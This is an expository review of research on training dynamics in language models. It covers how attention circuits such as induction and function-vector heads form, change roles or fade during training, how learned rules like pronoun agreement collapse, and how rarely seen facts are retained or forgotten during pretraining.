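A model can keep an early function while changing which of its parts perform it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked circuits, small sets of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them that can do a task almost as well as the full model.

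In one task, the model read "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and had to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". At each checkpoint, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered. They then left the top-ranked connections intact, replaced the activations on all the others with activations from a misleading sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and looked for the smallest intact set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

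The heads in the circuits changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens (step 2,000) and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion (step 14,000). The model's main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost this function near the end of training, as a head in a later layer became better at it. Performance on the tasks hardly changed.

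To find out whether the model's method had changed along with its heads, Tigges and colleagues divided the task with the two names into three steps:

1. some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice
2. others use this information to steer attention away from "John"
3. the last heads copy "Mary" to the output or lower the score of the repeated name.

For each step, they calculated

share explained = effect of ablating the expected type of head / effect of ablating everything that could contribute to the step

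Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed steady in the models the researchers tested, from 160 million parameters up. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The new heads therefore did the same kind of work as those they replaced. Other mechanisms could still have changed within the unexplained share, and harder tasks may allow more varied methods. The researchers also don't know what makes one head take over from another.

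Circuits in larger models generally kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next. This fits the idea that a model with many heads has less need to reassign them. However, some circuits changed considerably late in training, including the one for choosing between "he" and "she".

### Turnover in induction circuits

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, counted the induction heads that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE gained and lost. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for any one token. Xu examined eight checkpoints of OLMoE and ten of each of the other two models.

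The test sequences were random tokens that included a pair, A B, and later a second A. For each head, Xu calculated

induction selectivity = attention from the second A to B / attention B would receive if the head attended equally to every position

A head counted as part of the induction circuit if this ratio was at least 50. Xu tested every head at every checkpoint, because tracking only the heads in the final circuit would have missed any that left it earlier in training.

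Xu then compared the first circuit with the final one, using a measure called Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = number of heads in both circuits / number of heads in at least one of them

In Pythia, for example, five heads passed the test when the circuit first appeared and three passed at the end, but only two passed both times. That makes six different heads, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Xu's results imply these counts for the three models:

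| Model | First circuit | Final circuit | In both | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 heads | 3 heads | 2 heads | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 head | 3 heads | 1 head | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 heads | 4 heads | 2 heads | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Jaccard overlap treats gains and losses alike, so Pythia and OLMo have the same score even though OLMo only gained heads and Pythia also lost some. One of the heads OLMo gained rose in selectivity from 1 to 56. OLMoE lost heads too, and the losses in both Pythia and OLMoE were not borderline cases. The two most selective heads in OLMoE's first circuit fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. When Xu changed the selectivity threshold to other values between 30 and 100, the overlaps stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

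By contrast, no head stopped being an attention sink once it had become one. Attention sinks are heads that give a large share of their attention to the first token in the text, whatever it is. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. In OLMo, most of them formed long after the induction circuit. Three induction heads were present by 23 billion training tokens, and the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 billion and 264 billion.

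Turnover may also depend on how researchers build the model. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied language models that start with four layers and grow by repeatedly copying a block of layers from the middle, with the copies then training separately. Most of the strong induction heads in the finished model descended from heads that were already strong at induction early in growth. But they traced the final heads backwards, so the result does not show how many early induction heads lost their function.

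### What the lost induction heads became

A head that fails the selectivity test may still contribute to induction. Xu therefore set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured how often the model still predicted B. When the circuits had just formed, removing the heads that would later drop out lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points in both Pythia and OLMoE. By the end of training, the effect depended on what the heads had become:

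| Heads removed from the finished model | Final function | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia's three former induction heads | Attention sink | +0.3 |
| One former induction head in OLMoE | Attention sink | −0.3 |
| Another former induction head in OLMoE | Duplicate-token head | −3.1 |
| An OLMoE head that never did induction | Duplicate-token head | −3.2 |

A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, not to the token that followed it. The head in the last row did this throughout training. Removing random heads from the same layer instead lowered accuracy by only about 0.5 points on average, so finding the earlier copy seems to be part of how OLMoE does induction. The former induction head in the third row therefore changed function but still contributed to induction. In the standard two-head account, the induction head finds the match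 itself with help from an earlier head, so OLMoE may also have a second way of doing induction.

Testing for a single attention pattern can therefore overstate how much of an early circuit has been lost. However, induction heads became duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE, and Xu had only one training run of each model.

The finished models were only about 4% to 5% accurate on the artificial test, which uses random tokens, so the results are sensitive to chance. Removing heads when the circuits first formed lowered accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, so accuracy must have been at least 10% then. This drop over training makes it harder to accept Xu's conclusion that the ability stays stable while the heads change, although random tokens may be a poor guide to how well the models copy from real text.

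### From induction to function vectors

Some induction heads take on a more general role. Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can't copy the answer, "Cairo", because it isn't in the prompt. Certain attention heads seem to carry information about the task, which here is to name the capital. The sum of these heads' average outputs on such prompts is called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

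Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model.

Each head received two scores. For the induction score, the model read the same 50 random tokens twice in a row. The score is the average share of the head's attention that goes from each token in the second half to the token that followed it in the first half.

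For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that "Greece" might come with "Beijing". They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task:

function-vector score = model's output for the correct answer with the replacement − model's output for the correct answer without it

A high score means that this one head carries enough information about the task to help the model recover from the bad examples.

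Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others only 5% to 15% were. But function-vector heads still scored high on induction, usually around the 90th to 95th percentile, which could make induction heads look more important than they are. The researchers therefore removed heads of one kind while keeping the top 2% of the other kind, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

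In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did little more harm than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more. The relative importance of the two kinds of head may depend on how a model developed. Kapl and colleagues found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores harmed few-shot performance more in their grown model than in an ordinary one.

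Earlier work had linked in-context learning to induction heads partly because it used a different measure, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This difference shows how much a model gains from more text. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on this measure in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger ones. Barez and colleagues describe a related experiment in which changing the architecture to make induction easier gave one-layer models in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Induction therefore seems to cause one kind of in-context learning, but the ability to do a new task from examples needs a separate explanation.

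### A one-way change, and what it might mean

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models to see how induction heads and function-vector heads developed. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

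This is direct evidence that later training repurposes early heads. Yin and Steinhardt also conjecture that learning induction first helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but the observations do not establish this. Some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not all of them began as induction heads.

The direction of change is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Hardly any function-vector heads existed when the induction heads formed, so timing alone makes changes from induction to function vectors more likely than the reverse. Heads that already find relevant earlier tokens might be convenient to reuse, but training might develop function-vector heads from other heads if they were not available.

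Yin and Steinhardt also consider the possibility that these heads keep doing induction and combine it with another mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because they split their attention among more functions. Heads with low induction scores would also matter less for few-shot tasks, but removing them still caused substantial harm.

The two mechanisms may nevertheless be related. Symbolic induction heads follow patterns among abstract roles instead of particular tokens, such as the rule that the third item in a group repeats the second. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between these heads and the heads that produce function vectors, and describes a causal test in Google's Gemma 2-2B. Without examples in the prompt, the model followed the rule that the third item repeats the second 11% of the time. Adding the function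 vector raised accuracy to 89%, and switching off seven symbolic induction heads left it at that level. For the rule that the third item repeats the first, the same ablation reduced accuracy from 86% to 65%.

The function vector could therefore replace all of these heads' normal contribution for one rule and part of it for the other. This supports the idea that function vectors carry a more abstract form of induction. It does not show that simple copying must come first, because the test used only a fully trained model.

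### Suppressing induction during training

A direct test of the stepping-stone conjecture is to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether the model can still learn tasks from examples. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) report that they could not do this by changing the heads themselves. When they penalised the attention pattern typical of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to neighbouring positions instead.

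In an experiment on a 160-million-parameter model, researchers replaced a head's weights with new random ones whenever its induction score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as it would normally develop. As long as copying helps predict the training text, the induction function can return even after the heads that first performed it have been reset.

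Reweighting the training tokens is more effective. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained the 3-million-parameter model in which Hoogland and colleagues had identified stages LM1 to LM5. They estimated which tokens contributed most to forming the induction circuit. Almost no induction heads formed when these tokens had no weight in the loss. Quadrupling their weight made the heads form earlier, and models often had three of them instead of one or two. Wang and Murfet did not test whether other kinds of in-context learning survived when induction heads were suppressed.

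Şahin and colleagues did test this, in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if it completes a pair that has already occurred in the same text. If "per mile" appears twice, for example, the model still reads the second "mile" but gets no training signal for predicting it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. The researchers compared HAPAX with standard training on the same data:

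| Result for the 1-billion-parameter models | Standard training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at copying random sequences, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on 34 tasks that need more than copying, step 19,900 | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

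A third model, which left out the same number of tokens at random, copied random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time at step 5,000, so a general loss of training signal did not explain the suppressed copying.

The 34 tasks included translating words, changing verbs to the past tense and naming capitals. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. The model with standard training benefited from copying these answers, and did worse than the HAPAX model when the researchers excluded them. The two models began to improve on this stricter test at about the same time. In the 2.8-billion-parameter models, HAPAX led by a wider margin, 30.3% to 18.4%.

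Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, and removing them harmed performance on these tasks. This is strong evidence that models can develop function-vector heads without most of the usual sudden growth of induction heads. The heads that Yin and Steinhardt observed may still have changed from induction heads to function-vector heads.

A weaker version of the conjecture remains possible, because HAPAX did not remove induction completely. One head still had a high induction score and others had moderate ones. However, six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. Part of the remaining induction pattern may come from the random starting weights. When Şahin and colleagues gave an untrained model information about previous tokens from a trained one, the highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored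 highest were also among the top five after the model finished standard training.

A stricter version of HAPAX also left out pairs that nearly matched earlier ones. Copying fell further, but average accuracy on the tasks with the answer excluded was 12.8%, compared with 15.1% for standard training. Some induction may therefore be useful for learning other tasks. However, the stricter rule removed more than half of the tokens from the loss, so it probably also removed useful training signal unrelated to copying. The main 1-billion-parameter runs also ended soon after step 16,000, when function-vector heads emerge in Pythia, so they cannot show whether early induction matters over a full training run.

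## Strategies and rules that are learned and then displaced

Attention heads can change function while a model's performance on a task stays about the same. But sometimes a model stops using a working solution, even though its training data have not changed and its loss is still falling.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning slowly gave way to recall from the weights in 12-layer transformers. Each training sequence contained eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character had the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the sequence or recall it from its weights. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas earlier work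 on this task had stopped at 500,000, before in-context learning reached its peak. Copying was enough to label every training example correctly, so fitting the data did not require the switch to recall.

This loss of in-context learning is in a sense the opposite of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples learns a more general solution much later. Deeper models lost in-context learning about as quickly as shallow ones. The decline was slower when there were more characters to memorise, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. In-context learning also peaked much later and declined slowly when some characters were moderately more common than others, as some words are in natural language. If language models lose in-context learning in this way, the loss may therefore appear only after very long training.

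### Two strategies for labelling an image

In their 2025 study, Singh and colleagues looked for the cause in a two-layer network that saw only two labelled images before the one to label. It had no MLP layers, and there were 12,800 characters, many of them rotated or mirrored versions of others. The network learned two strategies:

- the context strategy finds the image in the sequence that shows the same character as the last one, and copies its label
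- the stored-label strategy recalls which label belonged to the character during training, but can give that label only if it appears somewhere in the sequence.

Both strategies give the right answer on training sequences, so the researchers wrote test sequences that separate them:

| Test sequence | Context strategy | Stored-label strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are 0 and 1, assigned at random | Correct | No better than chance |
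| The correct label is present, but no image matches the last one | No better than chance | Correct |
| The two labels have changed places | Gives the label in the sequence | Gives the label from training |
| Neither a matching image nor the correct label is present | Fails | Fails |

The last test requires recall without help from the sequence, and the network barely learned to do this. Even after a run 16 times as long as the main one, its accuracy was 0.08%.

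Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from using context to using stored labels.

The network's accuracy also fell on the test with labels 0 and 1. Because stored labels provide no competing answer in that test, the drop means that the network could no longer carry out the context strategy, not just that stored labels overrode it.

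### What changed in each layer

Swapping weights between checkpoints had traced the switch to the first layer, and the second layer was reused almost unchanged. The attention patterns suggest why the same second layer can work for both strategies. In both cases, its heads compare the last image with the information at each label's position, attend to the best match and copy that label to the output. Under the context strategy, first-layer heads at a label attend to the image just before it, so the label's position contains information about that image. After the switch, these heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer then supplies something like a typical image for that label, although they could not confirm this directly. If so, the second layer still matches images, but it compares the last image with a stored one instead of one in the sequence.

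The finished network depended heavily on this arrangement. Its accuracy on the second test in the table was 98.7%, where chance is 50%. Cutting off the first layer's influence on where the second layer attends reduced accuracy to 57.5%, and cutting off its influence on what the second layer copies reduced it to 59.3%. This dependence is surprising because a one-layer network can also learn the stored-label strategy.

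Training therefore kept the second-layer heads in use and repurposed the first-layer heads. However, the stored-label strategy did not depend on the context strategy forming first. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous position throughout training, the context strategy never appeared, but the stored-label strategy formed at about the usual time.

### How the strategies help and hinder each other

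Structure from the end of training helped the network learn the earlier context strategy, rather than the reverse. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on sequences in which the pairings of characters and labels changed every time, so that only the context strategy could work. It learned very slowly. When they gave it the second layer and unembedding from the end of normal training and held them fixed, it learned quickly.

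Those weights might have been useful only because the network they came from had once used the context strategy. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with weights from a network trained only on sequences that require stored labels. Weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run still allowed the context strategy to form. Earlier and later weights did not, probably because the second layer was at first too undeveloped and later too specialised.

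The early strategy thus formed with the help of structure it shared with the later one. A partly developed second layer was useful for both strategies, and the context strategy could use it sooner.

To test whether the two strategies compete, the researchers took networks that had learned only stored labels and continued training them on the normal data. Networks taken from early in the stored-label training still developed the context strategy for a time, but those that had fully formed the stored-label strategy never did.

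Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and they reproduced it in a minimal mathematical model. With one number in place of each list of numbers in the original, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

The numbers b and c represent the second layer, which both strategies use. The first layer contributes a to the context strategy and d to the stored-label strategy. The last term penalises having both at once, and μ makes the context strategy slightly worse in the long run.

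Suppose μ and α are both 0.1. When a, b and c have reached 1 and d is still 0, the context strategy is complete and the loss is 0.1. The loss can still fall if d grows, and it reaches zero when d is 1 and a has returned to 0. In the original model, d is a list of 160 numbers and a is a list of 20. Longer lists take longer to learn, so the context strategy forms first and then fades.

In the simulation, the stored-label strategy also briefly got slightly worse when the context strategy was nearly complete. Singh and colleagues then found a similar dip in the real network, which is some evidence that the simulation captures more than the pattern it was built to reproduce.

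If μ is zero, the context strategy alone brings the loss to zero, and nothing pushes d to grow. In normal training, the matching image is a different drawing of the same character, which makes matching harder, so Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing in both places. The context strategy then lasted, even though each character still had a fixed label that the network could have memorised. The same change worked in the 12-layer model, where in-context learning showed no sign of declining during the run.

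These results come mostly from networks without MLP layers. When the researchers added MLP layers and used only five drawings of each character, in-context learning faded and later returned.

### Other explanations for transience

Similar changes occur on a task with numbers. In Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, each sequence contains examples generated by a hidden rule of the form

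y = t · x + noise

The model has to predict y for a new x, and all the training sequences use rules from a fixed set. A general solution estimates t from the examples in the sequence. A specialised one averages the rules in the training set, giving each a weight of

e^(−squared error of the rule on the examples / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The specialised solution is more accurate on the training rules but worse on new ones.

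*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers memorise immediately when there are few rules, and often keep the general solution when there are many. With a moderate number, they approach the general solution and then move away from it.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity that Hoogland and colleagues used to identify stages. The general solution is simpler, so training can favour it at first despite its higher loss, and the more accurate specialised solution replaces it later. Their estimates of λ supported this explanation, although it relies on the same imperfect analogy between ordinary training and Bayesian inference.

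A newer paper, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026), questions whether two separate mechanisms are necessary. It studies kernel regression, which combines fixed features of its input and cannot form new circuits. As the amount of training data grew, kernel regression first learned the average training rule, then something close to the general solution, and finally the specialised one. The specialised solution is a sum of terms of increasing degree, and the terms up to degree three add up to nearly the general solution.

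In the kernel model, the later solution keeps the earlier terms and adds others, so predictions for new rules can get worse without any earlier structure disappearing. Turnbull and Simon found some support for this account in transformers. Removing the higher-order statistics of the training rules, without changing the number of rules, substantially delayed memorisation. But the theory describes separate fits to larger and larger datasets, not one network during training. It also cannot fully explain the image-label network, whose first-layer heads did change function.

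### A pronoun rule that rises and collapses

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, found a second case in a transformer with 11.5 million parameters trained on web text. They tested whether it matched pronouns to names, for example by making "she" more probable than "he" after "Sue cried because". In one run, accuracy reached 94% by step 925 but fell to near zero by step 3,500. The model still gave "he" after "Tom cried because", and the training data contained sentences supporting the rule throughout.

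Li and Sreedhar argue that the general preference for "he" in web text had displaced the rule. They measured the balance between the two with a contrast margin:

contrast margin = average of [log p(she | prompt) − log p(he | prompt)]

The average covers prompts with a girl's name. If a model gives "she" a probability of 6% and "he" 3%, the margin for that prompt is log 2, or about 0.7. A negative margin means "he" is more probable.

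The margin crossed zero at step 2,800 in one web run and step 2,900 in another, within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. In a third run, the margin was below the researchers' minimum for a valid measurement. The close timing is limited evidence about the mechanism because the two measures should normally fall together. Accuracy counts how often "she" scores higher than "he", and the margin averages the difference between the two scores.

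The margin is a better measure of how strong the rule was to begin with. On web text, its peak was between 1.1 and 1.9, depending on the run. On TinyStories, where the rule survived, the peak was between 13.8 and 22.3. A margin of 1.5 makes "she" about 4.5 times as probable as "he", which is enough for high accuracy, but the competing preference has to grow much less to override the rule than it would on TinyStories.

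The main test had only 12 items of this kind, so each was worth about 8 percentage points. In all three runs on the full web dataset, accuracy was still changing enough near the end that the outcome was unstable by Li and Sreedhar's own criteria. The rule also appeared and then collapsed on a broader set of 864 test items with different sentence patterns.

### How much supporting evidence a rule needs

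Li and Sreedhar conclude that whether a rule survives depends on its support frequency, or how often the training text follows the rule. For the pronoun rule, they counted how often "she" appeared within 16 tokens of a feminine cue and found about 1.7 cases per 1,000 tokens in TinyStories.

They trained models on each type of text with three different amounts of unique data and three random seeds. The rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs, although one web run ended at 77% accuracy, just below the 80% required to count as survival. Using less unique data changed how far accuracy fell but not which text preserved the rule. A model trained on TinyStories with the web runs' optimiser settings also kept the rule, ending at 93% accuracy.

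However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of support frequency, because the two kinds of text differ in many other ways. The main counting method failed on web text, where it found no girls' names in the form it searched for. A simpler count of adjacent words found 4,547 cases supporting the rule and 9,908 supporting the competing preference, a ratio of 0.46. Li and Sreedhar predicted that such ratios would correctly rank which rules survived, but both ranking predictions failed. Of the 42 predictions they recorded in advance, 12 were wrong, and they could not score another eight.

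Better evidence comes from editing one corpus. In TinyStories, the researchers changed "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel, so that "an apple" became "a apple". If S is the original number of correct uses, C is the number of incorrect ones and p is the share changed, then

ratio of correct to incorrect uses = (1 − p)S / (C + pS)

S was 485,862 and C was 20,731. The researchers trained three new models at each level and averaged their final accuracy at choosing "an" where it was correct:

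| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Correct uses for each incorrect one | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Unrelated rules, including the pronoun rule, stayed within five percentage points of their usual accuracy, so the damage was specific. It increased with every step. When a similar edit to pronouns after girls' names changed every "she", the average final margin on TinyStories fell from +3.68 to −2.99.

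Each model began training from random weights on the edited text, so the edits did not remove a rule from a model that already had it. A model trained on text that usually has "a apple" should learn to write "a apple". When the researchers changed every "an", the rule never formed. At 66.7%, the models learned the rule and then lost it, which is the result most like the collapse on web text.

### Adding evidence did not save the rule

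Li and Sreedhar then tried to preserve the pronoun rule on web text by adding sentences that followed it, with equal numbers for girls and boys, at up to three times the frequency of such sentences in TinyStories. No run both kept the rule and passed the control test with boys' names. One run reached 92% on girls' names, but only because it predicted "she" too often in general.

When support was as frequent as in TinyStories, the average final margin rose from −0.52 to +0.16, still far below the margins in models that kept the rule. Timing did not explain the failure. Models given all the additional evidence before step 2,400 ended with accuracies of 17%, 36% and 66%. The model that ended at 66% had reached 100% while it was still receiving the additional sentences, then got worse once they stopped. Giving all the evidence after step 2,800, by which point the rule had normally collapsed,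 did not restore it.

Li and Sreedhar describe this as an asymmetry, since changing the evidence can destroy a rule but adding evidence does not restore it. But the destructive edit changed sentences containing the names used in the test, while the added sentences used different names, so a model had to extend the rule from the new names to the old ones to pass. This meant a model could not pass by memorising the added sentences, but it also made restoration harder than destruction. Adding sentences with different names was not enough to restore the rule, and the experiment leaves open whether sentences with the test names would have been.

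### The same rule in larger models

Li and Sreedhar tested public checkpoints of five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the collapse depended on model size. All five models learned the pronoun rule early in training. The later collapse was most severe in the 70-million-parameter model, milder in the 160-million-parameter model, and absent in models with 410 million parameters or more. This fits the idea that larger models have room for both old and new solutions. But only two of the five models lost the rule, and the researchers did not edit the training data of any Pythia model, so all their causal evidence comes from models with 11.5 million parameters, 3.1 million of them outside the embeddings.

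Accuracy can drop early in training because one part of a mechanism develops before another, rather than because a rule is disappearing. In the task where John gives a drink to Mary, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that Pythia models prefer "John", the repeated name, for a period during training. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling. One group of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output, but the head that later suppresses that name had barely developed. Replacing that head's early weights with its final ones produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on the model's size.

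Here a later component corrected an early tendency. That tendency may still be present in the finished model, since replacing the activations at the first "John" with noise helped "Mary" about as much at the end of training as at the low point. Testing accuracy at only one early checkpoint could not distinguish this temporary imbalance from the lasting loss of the pronoun rule.

### What survives in each case

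In the image-label network, the second layer clearly survives. It performs almost the same operation under both strategies, and the later strategy depends on it. The first layer no longer contributes to in-context learning, because the heads that did so have a new function. None of the experiments measured how quickly the finished network could relearn the context strategy, so they do not establish that the strategy was erased.

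How much of the pronoun rule survives is less clear. Li and Sreedhar treat correct answers after "Tom cried because" as evidence that the rule was not erased, but a model that no longer connected names with pronouns and always preferred "he" would also answer correctly.

They also tested whether a simple classifier could read the name's gender from the activations at the position where the model predicts the pronoun. At the end of training, the classifier was right 96% of the time in the TinyStories models and 56% in the web models, compared with 50% by chance. If the gender information no longer reaches that position, the rule has been partly erased rather than just outweighed at the output.

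The classifier's earlier results weaken this conclusion. Its accuracy on the web models peaked at 74% around step 175, before the rule appeared in their output, and was only 50% to 64% while the rule was working. The models must have been using information that the classifier could not detect, so its low accuracy at the end does not show that the information was gone. The information could also have remained at the position of the name.

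Putting any single component's output from the peak checkpoint into the final web model recovered at most 38% of the lost margin. Putting one component's output from the final model into the peak checkpoint was enough to remove at least half of the margin there. The rule apparently needed several components to work together, so it could fail even if some of them had changed little.

Heads can also lose one function without getting worse overall. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained a model of the same size on text similar to TinyStories. Three of its eight structural abilities peaked and then declined in every run, including predicting the end of a sentence, which fell from 74% to 24%. At the end of training, removing certain heads improved an ability the model had lost but harmed a different one. Those heads were still useful,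 but the functions they had gained interfered with the lost ability.

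## How facts are learned and forgotten during pretraining

Evidence for the pronoun rule appeared constantly in the training text, but a single fact may appear only once in thousands of steps. In between, the model trains on other text, which can undo what it learned. Whether the model acquires the fact depends on how much of what it learns from each appearance lasts until the next.

### Inserting invented facts into training

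Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this with facts that no model could have seen before. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars led by a statesman named Zorgon. They then resumed the original training of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from three checkpoints, taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and added the invented passages to some of the batches. A third of the passages appeared ten times verbatim, 100 steps apart. Another third appeared ten times in different wordings, and the rest appeared once.

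At every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of the correct ending of various test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several statements. Two measures summarised the results:

effectivity = log-probability at the peak after an exposure − log-probability just before it

retainability = gain remaining t steps after the last peak / gain at the last peak

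Both gains in the second formula are relative to the model before it first saw the passage. The peak comes a few steps after the exposure because the optimiser carries part of each update into later ones.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then declined. The gains added up when the next exposure came before the previous gain had faded. Effectivity, the size of the jump, was higher in the larger model but about the same at all three checkpoints, even when the checkpoints used the same learning rate.

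### Why a rare fact may never accumulate

Retainability fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the last peak grew tenfold:

retainability ≈ a × log₁₀(τ / t)

Here a is the share of the gain lost with each tenfold increase in the number of steps, and τ is the number of steps after which no gain remains. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. For the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, when passages were repeated word for word and the test sentences came from those passages, a was 0.25 and the fitted line reached zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. On this curve, the model keeps 60% of its gain after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

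Suppose that each exposure adds 0.2 to the log-probability of the right answer and that every gain fades separately along this curve. If the fact appears every 1,000 steps, the gain left just before the next exposure settles at

0.2 × [R(1,000) + R(2,000) + … + R(24,000)] ≈ 0.49

where R is retainability. This makes the answer e^0.49, or about 1.6, times as probable as it was before training on the fact. The result depends heavily on the interval:

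| Steps between exposures | Earlier exposures that still contribute | Gain left before the next exposure | Effect on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 249 | 5.35 | 210 times higher |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.49 | 1.6 times higher |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.02 times higher |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 | None |

A model makes no lasting progress on learning a fact that appears once every 30,000 steps, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between appearances that still allows progress, and suggest that this threshold explains why language models learn so little about obscure subjects.

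The threshold is much less certain than the fading. The researchers followed the facts for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so a zero point at 25,000 steps is a long extrapolation. If the real curve levels off above zero, even very rare facts would slowly accumulate. Related facts in the training data might also help the model retain a rare one.

The model forgot facts faster with smaller batches. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, a increased from 0.25 to 0.31 and the zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Much of this drop occurs because each step covered only a sixteenth as much text. Measured in steps, the zero point fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. But how often a fact appears depends on the amount of text, so larger batches should still help a model retain rare facts. Each exposure did have a larger immediate effect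 with the smaller batches, however.

Identical repeats raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did, but most of this advantage had disappeared by the end of the measurements. For sentences taken from the passages, the forgetting rate a was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.21 after paraphrases. Chang and colleagues see this faster forgetting as one reason removing duplicates from training data improves models. However, the 1-billion-parameter model at its middle checkpoint forgot slightly faster after paraphrases, so the pattern may not be general.

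### Recall circuits form before the facts

The OLMo checkpoints could already store facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines how that ability develops in transformers trained from scratch on fictional biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The text always gave the name and the type of attribute before the attribute's value, so the loss on the value measured recall. The researchers tested each person's facts in wordings the model had not seen for that person.

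A model that knows how common each answer is, but nothing about individuals, can do no better than a loss of

−Σ p(answer) × log p(answer)

With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, this is log 100, or about 4.6. Training had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common the answers were, and its loss fell to this level.
2. The loss stayed there, for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
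3. The loss fell further as the model learned facts about individuals.

Earlier research found that when a transformer recalls such a fact, an early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token, MLP layers retrieve stored information about the person, and a later attention layer moves the relevant attribute to the position where the model predicts it. Zucchet and colleagues argue that until the later attention layer learns to do this, errors in the answer barely affect how the model processes the name, so the MLP layers get little training signal.

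Researchers saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposed them on new models trained from scratch. When the patterns came from after the original model's plateau in factual recall, the new model had no plateau. The patterns improved mainly during the plateau, while recall did not. This is strong evidence that learning facts depends on attention circuits that form earlier.

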